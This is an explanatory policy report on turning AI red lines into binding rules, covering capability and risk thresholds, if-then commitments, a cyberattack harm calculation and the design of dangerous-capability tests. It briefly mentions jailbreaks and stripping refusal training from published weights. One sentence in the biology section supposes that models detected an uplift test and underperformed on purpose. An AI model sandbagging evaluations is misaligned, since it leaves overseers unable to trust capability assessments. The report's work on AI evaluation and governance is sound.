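# How an AI red line becomes binding policy: from evaluation design to adoption by developers and regulators

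## What an AI red line is and the steps it passes through

An AI red line is a proposed limit on what AI systems may be able to do, or on what people may do with them. Its proposers want nobody to cross it, or nobody to cross it without specified safeguards. Commonly proposed red lines include helping a novice make a biological weapon and breaking into computer networks. Scientists, campaigners, governments and AI companies have proposed such limits. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began in September 2025, calls on governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" ones.

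A sentence such as "AI must not be able to break into computer networks" binds nobody by itself. Someone has to choose the networks, tools and time limit for a test of that ability, and someone has to judge from the results whether a given model has it. That judgment needs a consequence, and someone needs the power to enforce it when the developer would rather release the model. Many proposals stop well short of this. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight co-authors, lists "no breaking into computer systems" among nine candidates but adds that listing a candidate does not mean advocating that it be put into regulation.

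### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

Russell and his co-authors divide red lines into unacceptable uses, which restrict people, and unacceptable behaviours, which restrict the AI system itself. For example, the EU AI Act bans the use of AI for public social scoring, whatever the software is capable of, and penalises violations. A red line on behaviour might be that an AI agent must not spy through webcams, even when doing so would help with a legitimate request.

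A limit on capability sits further back. It concerns what a model could do if somebody competent tried to make it, whether or not it normally refuses. The reason for going that far back is that refusals are weak. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, points out that users can "jailbreak" a model, which means getting it to break its rules through certain patterns of dialogue. Anyone who holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work, may be able to undo its refusal training altogether. (Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of the AI company Anthropic.)

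But an ability does no harm by itself. A security tester hired by a hospital uses the same skills as an attacker breaking into its network. So limits on capability are usually conditional, requiring that a model with a given ability have certain safeguards. AI companies have adopted this form, though it is weaker than the "non-negotiable prohibitions" in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay from the campaign's side. From here on, this report focuses on limits on capability.

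### Thresholds and the if-then commitment

The most direct way to draw a red line would be to set a risk threshold, which is a level of expected harm, or of probability of harm, that someone has judged unacceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. An AI risk threshold might cap how much a system adds to the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage, but nobody can yet estimate that figure reliably. Aviation regulators have empirical data and understand the failures well. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Frontier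 Model Forum, 2025), an industry paper, acknowledges that AI lacks the historical data and may fail in unprecedented ways.

Developers therefore mostly rely on a capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers a required response. Testers can measure ability more easily than risk, but ability is a proxy, since risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society has prepared.

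Legislators have used an even cruder measure, the compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation that determines which models or companies a law covers. The EU AI Act, for example, classifies general-purpose models as posing "systemic risk" if their training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Computation is easy to count and to forecast before training starts, but the amount used doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous a model is. Koessler and colleagues propose using compute as a first filter, capability as the trigger for safeguards, and risk estimates to help decide where to set that trigger.

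An alert threshold is a level of ability, set below the capability threshold, that triggers closer testing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, places "pre-hazard thresholds" before "hazardous capability thresholds" in its template, the *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model, such as access limits, misuse filters, monitoring or protection of the weights. A safety framework is the document in which a developer publishes its thresholds and the safeguards tied to each capability threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a document. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight stated conditions for halting development.

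Karnofsky uses the term "if-then commitment" for a commitment of this form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary. In his worked example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively, giving them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent. For Y, the developer may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.

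A regulator could use a compute threshold to decide which developers must test for X. A risk threshold, if anyone had set one, would be the reason the figure is 10 percent rather than 1 or 40. An alert threshold could be a good score on written chemistry and biology questions, which are far easier than coaching an amateur through the work. A model that does badly on the questions is unlikely to coach effectively, so the developer can put off the expensive tests until a model does well.

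### The steps from a harm to an enforced rule

A limit of this kind passes through seven steps.

| Step | What it produces | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A threat model: a plausible path from a model's ability to severe damage | Developers' safety teams, outside researchers, experts in the field concerned |
| Threshold | A description of the level of ability that matters, ideally with an alert threshold below it | Developers, sometimes with advice from government institutes |
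| Test | Evaluations that show how close a model is | Developers, government AI institutes, specialist groups |
| Written commitment | An if-then clause naming the response | Developers' policy and legal staff, or legislative drafters |
| Adoption | A policy in force, or a statute | Company leadership and boards, or legislatures |
| Determination | A formal decision that a model has or has not crossed the threshold | Company leadership, on staff advice |
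| Outside check | An audit, a second set of tests or an enforcement action | Auditors, government institutes, regulators |

Real cases do not follow this order. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) reviewed the thresholds that companies had published by then and found that the companies had not explained how they arrived at any of them. He did not fault them for this, because thorough research could have taken years while the models kept improving. But the omission causes trouble later, because test designers have very little to work from when nobody has traced a threshold back to a harm.

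Much depends on determination, which takes place almost entirely inside the developer. Under OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the leadership approves or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process, so everyone involved belongs to the company whose product is at stake.

### Four degrees of bindingness

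A company's own policy is the least binding, because the company it constrains can also edit it. Anthropic (2026) describes its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as "voluntary". First released in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023), the policy had reached version 3.3 by May 2026. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, just as its models were approaching or reaching the framework's highest thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A rewrite can tighten a policy as well as loosen it.

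A public promise puts a company's reputation at stake. Sixteen companies made one at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. In October 2026 the White House and some of the leading companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary document that Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees as a path toward self-regulation. The prospect of embarrassment is the main thing that holds signatories to such commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the thinking behind Anthropic's policy, argues that a commitment need not be ironclad if companies will work to avoid falling short of a standard they have publicly associated with safety. That seems right, provided that outsiders can see the shortfall and that companies would find the embarrassment worse than complying.

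California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, makes a company's own policy legally binding. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic capabilities, but it still chooses those thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has stricter requirements for form. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.

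One company can be subject to several of these regimes at once. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers catastrophic risks under the California act and systemic risks under the EU one. The company kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including voluntary internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

A red line is most binding when a law or treaty sets it, because no developer can then move it. The EU AI Act does this for uses such as social scoring. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable, but found in 2024 that regulators had not yet adopted any thresholds for capabilities. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, but in 2024 he thought it was too early for the law to prescribe particular if-then commitments.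 He wanted companies to find out first which ones were practical.

### What makes a line usable

A red line can be legally binding and still be badly drawn. One requirement is that the harm it guards against be severe, or the burden of the safeguards will outweigh their benefits. Karnofsky looked for AI abilities that carry a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. Large-scale fraud may fail this test, because early incidents could push banks to improve their detection before losses grew that large.

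People also have to be able to observe whether a model has crossed a red line. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* recommends defining which behaviour is definitely acceptable and which is definitely not, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. Self-replication suits this approach because copying is an identifiable act, but "power-seeking" does not, because a system may gather computing power for a harmless project its user requested.

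Companies' thresholds have tended to be loosely defined. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes them as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Anthropic had quantified only one of its thresholds, for the acceleration of AI research, and had not indicated how it would measure that acceleration.

Making a red line more precise can also weaken its connection to the risk, though. AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) raised what the study calls a specification problem. One participant said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk that motivated it. For example, a benchmark score is easy to check but may measure the wrong thing. Karnofsky's answer is the "limit eval", the hardest test of the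 ability that anyone could run in practice, such as having the model walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Testers can then design tests that are easier to run and use them as prerequisites for the limit eval. This is a good solution where a safe stand-in for the harmful task exists.

A model must also reach the threshold before it can cause the harm. Tests can underestimate a model's abilities, since it may do better with different prompts or more tools, and Karnofsky doubts that anyone will ever fully rule out a dangerous ability. He suggests a buffer, so that the response starts when tests show the ability is near. But the buffer can be too wide, and one of the researchers in the 2026 interviews warned that early red lines could handicap beneficial development.

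A red line also needs a response that someone can carry out. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, named dangerous levels of capability but left the company to choose safeguards for each level case by case. Naming safeguards is not enough if they do not exist yet. Making models reliably refuse harmful requests was an unsolved research problem when Karnofsky wrote, and protecting weights against determined thieves takes long preparation. If a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready, the only response left is to stop, and a developer should know that when it signs.

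### A running example

The following line is an illustration, and no company or government has adopted it in these words:

> No developer may deploy an AI model that can complete a multi-step network intrusion without human help, unless specified safeguards are in place.

A multi-step intrusion means breaking into one of an organisation's computers and moving from there to others that hold something of value. Developers' actual thresholds describe similar abilities. Anthropic's 2025 policy referred to the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the company's Critical level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human intervention, or devise and execute a novel attack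 on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its Astra model meets this threshold.

The illustrative line is vaguer than OpenAI's. It gives no number of steps and no success rate, so a model that gets through once in a hundred attempts might or might not count. "Without human help" could rule out restarting a crashed tool, or only choosing the next move. The word "deploy" leaves out a model that the developer runs only for its own staff, whereas OpenAI's Critical level requires safeguards during development too. The line doesn't specify the safeguards or who makes the determination. It also doesn't specify what the intruder reaches, so a model that can empty a small firm's unpatched file server fits the description as well as one that can shut down a regional power grid, and very few people would want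 the same rule for both.

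## Deriving a capability threshold from the harm to be prevented

A break-in at a small firm and one at a power grid call for different rules because the damage differs so much. One way to set a capability threshold is therefore to decide how much damage is tolerable, then work out what a model would have to be able to do to cause more. Koessler and colleagues recommend this order, but developers have mostly started with the capabilities that worried them.

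### Fixing the acceptable risk first

The first stage is to set a risk threshold and decide what it covers, because the number means little otherwise. US aerospace regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards of a rocket launch (flying debris, toxic release and blast), then switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total allowed risk barely changed, but comparing 30 with 100 could make the new rule look much looser. The period covered also matters, because developing a biological weapon may take several years, and a threshold that counts only harm within twelve months would miss the resulting harm.

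For a harm that already exists, such as cybercrime, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the increase that AI causes, measured in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks adds far more deaths than a 5 percent rise in deaths from sharks. The baseline for that increase is harder to choose. It could be a world without AI or a world with the models that rivals already sell. If a company may also include the models it expects rivals to release, every company can behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

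A regulator can set two limits. In the UK nuclear industry, the upper limit on the yearly risk of death is one in 10,000, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Many industries apply the principle that, between two such limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Some regulators are also stricter about large accidents. For example, the Dutch nuclear limit falls a hundredfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold.

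The second stage uses a risk model, which maps the pathways from a capability to the harm. The developer looks for the level of capability at which the estimated risk exceeds the limit, and for safeguards that would bring the risk back below it. That level becomes the capability threshold. The developer then tests each new model for the capability instead of estimating its risk from scratch.

Koessler and colleagues would let a company leave a capability threshold where it is, even though the estimated risk is over the limit, if the capability brings large benefits or the company has good reasons to distrust the estimate. This exception is sensible given how poor today's estimates are, but it gives companies a lot of discretion, because good reasons to distrust an AI risk estimate are easy to find.

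### Relying on expert judgement instead

Most companies have skipped the first stage and relied on specialists to judge which abilities would be dangerous. This is much faster, and a company that waited for a reliable risk estimate would still have no threshold. The Frontier Model Forum defends capability thresholds as a compromise that developers can use while risk estimates remain uncertain.

But nobody can tell how much risk such a threshold permits. Koessler and colleagues found that companies had mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and had left out how likely that harm was. A threshold set this way can be too strict, for instance when few malicious people could get hold of the model. A company can also tolerate far more expected harm in one field than in another without noticing.

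Different companies' thresholds are hard to compare for the same reason. The cyber threshold in Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", while OpenAI's High threshold describes what the model can do, such as automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same model could meet OpenAI's definition without meeting DeepMind's.

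Risk modelling still relies on experts, but they answer smaller questions, such as how often a particular step of an attack succeeds. Critics can then dispute one answer without rejecting the rest. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step to different assessors, which makes it harder for anyone to bias the overall estimate toward the result they want.

Suitable experts are scarce, though. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* draws on a workshop of 22 specialists, who noted that few people know both a field such as cybersecurity and how AI is developing. They considered filling the gap with generalist forecasters or with language models simulating experts.

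Even good estimates are hard to combine, because a risk model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be correlated. Most existing risk models treat all the inputs as independent. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, so multiplying the two probabilities as if they were independent will tend to understate the chance that it succeeds at both.

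### The calculation for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues carry the method through to a dollar figure for cyberattacks. For each route of attack, such as phishing or ransomware, they multiply three quantities:

> expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

In their general formula, they do this once with AI and once without, subtract the second result from the first, and add up the differences across all the routes. They then multiply the total by an exposure factor for how the developer releases the model. Letting anyone use the model through the developer's servers counts as 1, tighter access counts as less than 1, and publishing the weights counts as 2, because anyone can then copy the model and strip out its safety training.

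Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti produced the estimate in 2026 by scaling up British and American victim surveys and comparing them with spending on security. Anterola and colleagues treat the $16.6 billion in losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound.

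The table shows how they divide the $500 billion among ten routes, with the last four combined. It also shows what they think public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) would add.

| Route of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Extra attempts with AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | $80bn | 16 million | 12% | $19.2bn |
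| Simple malware | $40bn | 3 million | 12% | $7.2bn |
| Business email fraud | $85bn | 300,000 | 20% | $15.0bn |
| Ransomware against small firms | $55bn | 50,000 | 30% | $8.25bn |
| Ransomware and network takeover at larger companies | $100bn | 5,000 | 60% | $12.0bn |
| Data theft and extortion at larger companies | $50bn | 2,500 | 60% | $6.0bn |
| Four most sophisticated routes | $90bn | about 160 | 1% or less | $0.25bn |
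| Total | $500bn | | | $67.9bn |

For example, criminals without AI make 50,000 attempts a year at ransomware and network takeover at larger companies. Half succeed, and each success does $4 million of damage, for a total of $100 billion. Public access to the model adds 5,000 attempts, or 10 percent more. These succeed 60 percent of the time, the rate at which Mythos Preview completed a simulated corporate intrusion, so they add $12 billion of damage a year (5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million).

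Anterola and colleagues set the limit at $1 billion a year, a figure they take from the legal definition of catastrophic risk in California's Senate Bill 53. They conclude that exposure would have to fall to about 1.5 percent of public access. Dividing $1 billion by 0.015 gives about $67 billion, which matches the total in the table apart from rounding.

All the dollar figures scale with the baseline. With a baseline of $100 billion, the low end of the range, the added harm under public access is a fifth as large, or $13.6 billion, and exposure would have to fall to about 7.4 percent. With a baseline of $1 trillion, the high end, exposure would have to fall to about 0.7 percent.

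| Form of release | Exposure factor | Added harm, $100bn baseline | Added harm, $500bn baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 2 | $27.2bn | $135.8bn |
| Public access | 1 | $13.6bn | $67.9bn |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $7.9bn | $39.3bn |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.06bn | $0.32bn |
| Developer's own staff only | about 0 | under $0.01bn | under $0.01bn |

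The factor for vetted access is highest for government hackers, who can pose as legitimate customers more easily than petty criminals can, while the factor for filtered access is highest for the least skilled attackers. On these figures, public access is far over the limit even with the lowest baseline, and vetted access is under it.

### How much the figure can bear

Anterola and colleagues describe nearly all their inputs as their own priors, chosen to illustrate the method. The $500 billion total has outside support, but they picked the figures for each route to add up to it. The exposure factors have no source. For vetted access, they assume that checks on customers would remove 99.9 percent of the exposure to the least skilled attackers. If the checks let through ten times as much exposure at every skill level, the added harm would be $3.2 billion and vetted access would fail too.

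They also have two figures for the chance of completing an intrusion at a larger company: 60 percent from the simulation, and 8.4 percent from multiplying the chances of success at each step, taken from an earlier study of ransomware. They do not resolve this sevenfold gap, but using the lower figure would bring the total down only to about $52 billion.

Other choices in the calculation mean that the $67.9 billion total is neither a lower nor an upper bound. The table counts only additional attempts, whereas the general formula would also include existing criminals who succeed more often with AI's help. If they reached the same success rates as the newcomers on the first six routes, the total would rise by about $96 billion. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of AI for defence, although a model that can find security flaws also helps people to patch them. If defensive AI cancelled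 out all the added harm on the first four routes, about $18 billion would remain.

The comparison with $1 billion is also weak. The Californian figure refers to damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a year's total, mostly from small crimes. Millions of phishing attempts that bring in $10,000 per success are not a catastrophe as the law defines it. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use $1 billion only as an order of magnitude. But that leaves no particular reason for choosing it, so the first stage of the two-stage method is in effect still missing. On their central estimate, $1 billion is 0.2 percent of what cybercrime already costs, and a regulator could reasonably pick a limit ten times higher or lower.

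The more serious problem is that the total depends little on how good the model is at intrusion. Almost three quarters of it comes from the first four routes, which are mostly simple crimes. If a model never completed the simulated intrusion and the inputs for those crimes stayed the same, the total would still be about $50 billion, or fifty times the limit. So the total cannot show how good at intrusion a model has to be before the safeguards should apply.

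Anterola and colleagues set their lowest cyber threshold at the point where models first complete the whole simulated intrusion, and write that this threshold would stand even if the dollar figures changed. The sum instead helps determine how tightly a developer must restrict access to a model that crosses it.

Better inputs would help only up to a point, because risk modellers usually check a model against past events, as insurers do with floods, and the AI catastrophes in question have not happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* adds that setting thresholds may require cautious upper estimates, while a model that covers only some of the possible scenarios tends to give a lower one. The workshop participants favoured building several models on different assumptions. Two models might give different dollar estimates but still show the same safeguard helping most, which would be useful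 to know.

There is also little guidance on how to report such results. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns against settling too early on a simplified risk score, because one AI risk may cover many interacting scenarios.

### The running example, with a number

The method gives a clearer answer when the harm is narrower, as the line on network intrusion can illustrate. Suppose a regulator will accept at most $1 billion a year of added harm from one route, ransomware and network takeover at larger companies. Using the inputs above, public access to a capable model leads to 5,000 extra attempts, each of which does $4 million of damage if it succeeds. If they all succeeded, the harm would be $20 billion. The limit allows a twentieth of that, so the capability threshold is a success rate of 5 percent. The line could then read:

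> No developer may deploy an AI model that can take over a larger company's network without human help in at least one attempt in twenty, unless specified safeguards are in place.

This threshold is still only an illustration that nobody has adopted, but it now has a target and a success rate, and a critic can say which input is wrong. With the $100 billion baseline and a fifth as many attempts, the threshold would be 25 percent. The number of attempts is probably the weakest input, because a model that needs no human help could let one criminal launch thousands. With 50,000 extra attempts, the threshold would drop to 0.5 percent. A threshold for power grids would need a separate calculation.

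Anterola and colleagues considered a cut-off such as 5 percent for their threshold but decided against it because someone would have to defend the exact value. They used the first complete intrusion instead, which is harder to dispute. However, this threshold has no stated connection to an amount of harm.

### Why biology yields no number

Anterola and colleagues try the same method on biological weapons but stop before reaching a figure. The main obstacle is the evidence rather than the companies' wording, since the lower thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all roughly describe substantial help for people with modest skills or resources.

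Cybercrime leaves records of all three quantities in the formula, so a bad estimate will eventually conflict with the data. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that their base rate is effectively zero. There are no comparable records of how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they kill. Experts can still estimate these quantities, and a careful procedure can make their estimates more consistent, but nobody can check the estimates against data from real attacks.

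Tests of AI models don't fill the gap, because no standard test covers the whole path to an attack. Many tests measure knowledge, and models have reached the top of the scale or overtaken experts on some of them. But an attack also has stages that require materials, equipment and practical skill. An attacker has to get through every stage, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each one. A big gain in knowledge therefore raises the overall chance only a little as long as success at the practical stages remains very unlikely.

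Anterola and colleagues warn against taking much comfort from this. New AI tools and laboratory automation are lowering the practical barriers too. And where an attacker can choose among several ways to complete a stage, simply multiplying the stages' probabilities together understates the chance of success.

The trials that come closest to the full task measure uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than without it. Anthropic found an uplift of 1.82 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times for Claude Opus 4.5, just below the doubling it had chosen in advance as a warning sign. It then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the company gave no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the dip may be noise. The models may also have detected the test and underperformed.

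Anterola and colleagues instead specify how a threshold could be calculated. Experts would estimate the uplift at each stage, with a range of uncertainty, and a simulation would combine the estimates. A model would cross the threshold if the overall chance of success rose by more than a set ratio, such as a doubling, at the 90th percentile of the simulated outcomes. The gain would have to come from the practical stages. No one has produced those estimates, so biological thresholds still have to rest on expert judgement. It is better for a developer to admit this than to publish a number that nobody can defend.

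### A speed limit for automated AI research

AI systems that do AI research pose a different problem, because no single pathway connects this ability with a harm. The worry is that they would speed up AI progress until defences against every other risk fell behind. Anterola and colleagues therefore look for a rate of progress that the leading companies have already, in effect, agreed to treat as a trigger, instead of starting from expected harm.

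In the versions they compared, Anthropic's threshold was a doubling of the rate of progress, and OpenAI's was progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months. Google DeepMind's referred only to progress "substantially accelerating". Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds are close. A year at double speed brings two years' progress, a gain of one year. If "several months" means three, OpenAI's version brings fifteen months' progress in three months, which is also a gain of one year. They propose a common threshold of progress at five times the trend or more for at least three months.

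Applying it takes three steps:

1. Measure progress. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and can take in new ones as models max out the old.
2. Fix a baseline trend from a set period in the past. If the baseline moved, a steady acceleration would raise it too, and no model might ever break the trend.
3. Compare a company's newest frontier model with one that it released at least three months earlier. The gain in score per year, divided by the baseline trend, has to reach five.

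They tested this on one model, Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161. Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, had scored 145, so the gain was 16 points, or 43.6 points a year. Their baseline was the slope between two older Anthropic models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 16.4 points a year. Mythos Preview's rate was 2.66 times the baseline, too low to cross the threshold. It would have needed a score of about 175.

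The result is fairly robust to the choice of baseline, since the ratio would reach five only if the trend were little more than half as steep. But the test exposes a gap in the rule. A company that kept up 2.66 times the normal speed would gain an extra year of progress in a little over seven months. Anterola and colleagues used that same gain to show that the two companies' thresholds were equivalent, yet the rule would never trigger, because it depends only on speed. Anthropic's own wording might well cover this case if AI had caused much of the acceleration. A rule that added up progress above trend would also cover it.

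The threshold also detects an acceleration only after the fact, because the gain in a model's score comes from research that people and earlier models did before the new model existed. A company could delay a release to spread the gain over more months. And the score cannot show whether progress sped up because of automated research or because the company bought more chips. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress may justify more safeguards whatever the cause, which seems right for a trigger meant to give defenders time.

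Outsiders can check this threshold more easily than the other two if they have comparable scores, though Anthropic calculated its figures from its own selection of benchmarks. But the number five comes from what companies had already accepted, and nobody has shown that progress at five times the trend is dangerous while progress at three times is tolerable.

### Who should decide what risk is acceptable

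No calculation can determine how much risk a society should accept. Koessler and colleagues want regulators to set the limit because the harm from a catastrophe would fall mostly on people outside the company. A company has an incentive to set a high limit or to produce a low estimate of its own risk.

Many experts worry about conflicts of interest in setting thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of the 379 people invited in autumn 2024, about 70 percent of whom came from the OECD's network of AI experts, 166 took part. They agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54). Letting companies alone set thresholds got the lowest score of all (−1.43), and respondents also opposed leaving the decision to governments alone (−0.42).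 They preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08).

Respondents agreed less about how to justify a threshold. Basing capability thresholds on threat models scored 1.05, while deriving them from risk thresholds, as in the two-stage method, scored only 0.54. Private-sector respondents, the group closest to the companies that would have to apply the two-stage method, gave it an average of −0.08, compared with 0.70 from everyone else. Opinion was evenly balanced, at 0.00, on whether exceeding a risk threshold should strictly rule out deployment.

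These averages describe only the people who chose to answer, and many of them skipped questions. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds are a good tool, and they acknowledge that the survey may have implied that thresholds are. Jonas Schuett, who led the survey, also co-authored the two-stage method with two others.

Aviation, with its one-in-a-billion limit and its empirical data on failures, is the usual model for setting a risk threshold properly. But regulators cannot get the limit itself from data alone. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. A few looked at the risks people accept in everyday life, such as driving, and fewer still weighed costs against benefits systematically. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion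 per year, depending on the industry and country.

Maritime regulators did try to weigh benefits against harms. They borrowed aviation's ratio of benefits to deaths, with company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied it to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it leaves out much of the value of a scientific discovery and does not account for who bears the risk.

The regulator could set the acceptable risk and leave each company to derive its own capability thresholds and show its reasoning. The regulator would need enough expertise to check the companies' estimates, and perhaps to produce its own. Each side would also need information from the other, because companies know what their models can do and governments know more about who might attack and where society is vulnerable. When Schuett and colleagues asked about a similar arrangement, in which governments set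 outer bounds and companies set individual thresholds, the average answer was −0.03.

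## Designing the test that shows whether the threshold is crossed

Once a threshold is set, a tester has to find out whether a given model crosses it. For the line on network intrusion, this means measuring how often the model takes over a company's network without human help. The tester has to choose an indicator, a task, the tools and computation the model gets, the number of trials, and the result that counts as crossing. Any of these choices can reverse the conclusion, so the tester should fix them before seeing results.

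### Choosing the indicator

The indicator is the score used as a proxy for the ability. Anterola and colleagues judge candidate indicators by three criteria from an earlier study of risk modelling. First, today's models must not already score near the maximum, because a "saturated" test cannot distinguish a capable model from a more capable one. Second, independent groups must have reproduced the results. Third, the score must be directly relevant to the harm.

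Hardly any cyber test meets all three. Cybench is a public set of puzzles in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string of text. Several companies use it, but the best models now solve about 93 percent of it. CyberGym, in which models write attacks on known flaws in real software, is harder, with a top success rate of about 20 percent on its full set of 1,507 tasks. But GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scored 81.8 percent on a subset that OpenAI ran with its own set-up. A threshold of 50 percent on CyberGym would therefore mean little unless it also specified the tasks and the set-up.

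Anterola and colleagues prefer a simulated company network, or cyber range, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It comes closest to the harm, but no outside group had replicated AISI's results, so it falls short on the second criterion. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) addresses this with open ranges that any group can rerun.

### What each kind of test can prove

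In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report released with the model, Anthropic divides its tests into two kinds. A rule-out test can show that a model has not crossed a threshold, and a rule-in test can show that it has. A high score on a rule-out test removes one reason to think the model is below the threshold, but it doesn't show that the model has crossed it. On the long virology tasks, for example, a score under 50 percent rules the ability out, a score over 80 percent rules it in, and a score in between means more testing is needed.

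An easy test is suitable for ruling out that a model has crossed the threshold, because a model that fails a simplified version of a task will almost certainly fail the real one. Showing that a model has crossed the threshold requires a test about as hard as the real task.

| Kind of test | What it can establish | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark | That a model lacks a skill the harm requires, if it scores low after a serious effort to help it | A high score on separate skills does not show that the model can combine them |
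| Simulated network | That a model can carry out a whole attack under stated conditions | Real networks usually have people and software defending them |
| Human uplift trial | How much better a group of people do with the model than without it | Few participants, and a safe task in place of the harmful one |
| Expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model freely | That a dangerous result is possible, since one verified example is enough | If the experts find nothing, they may not have looked in the right place |

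OpenAI used both benchmarks and red-teaming when it judged that its Astra model met the Critical cyber threshold. Experts tested the model against a hardened browser and operating system, and it built working attacks on both using previously unknown flaws. Those attacks are more convincing evidence than any benchmark score, but if the red-teaming had produced none, OpenAI could not have concluded that Astra was safe.

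### AISI's 32-step network

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) describes the range, called "The Last Ones". A model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete 32 steps, from scouting the machines to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The range has about 20 machines on four subnets, according to a later AISI report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

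No model finished the test before April 2026, when Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 followed with 2 of 10. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview.

| Model | Released | Average steps completed, of 32 | Full completions |
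|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 for a newer version |

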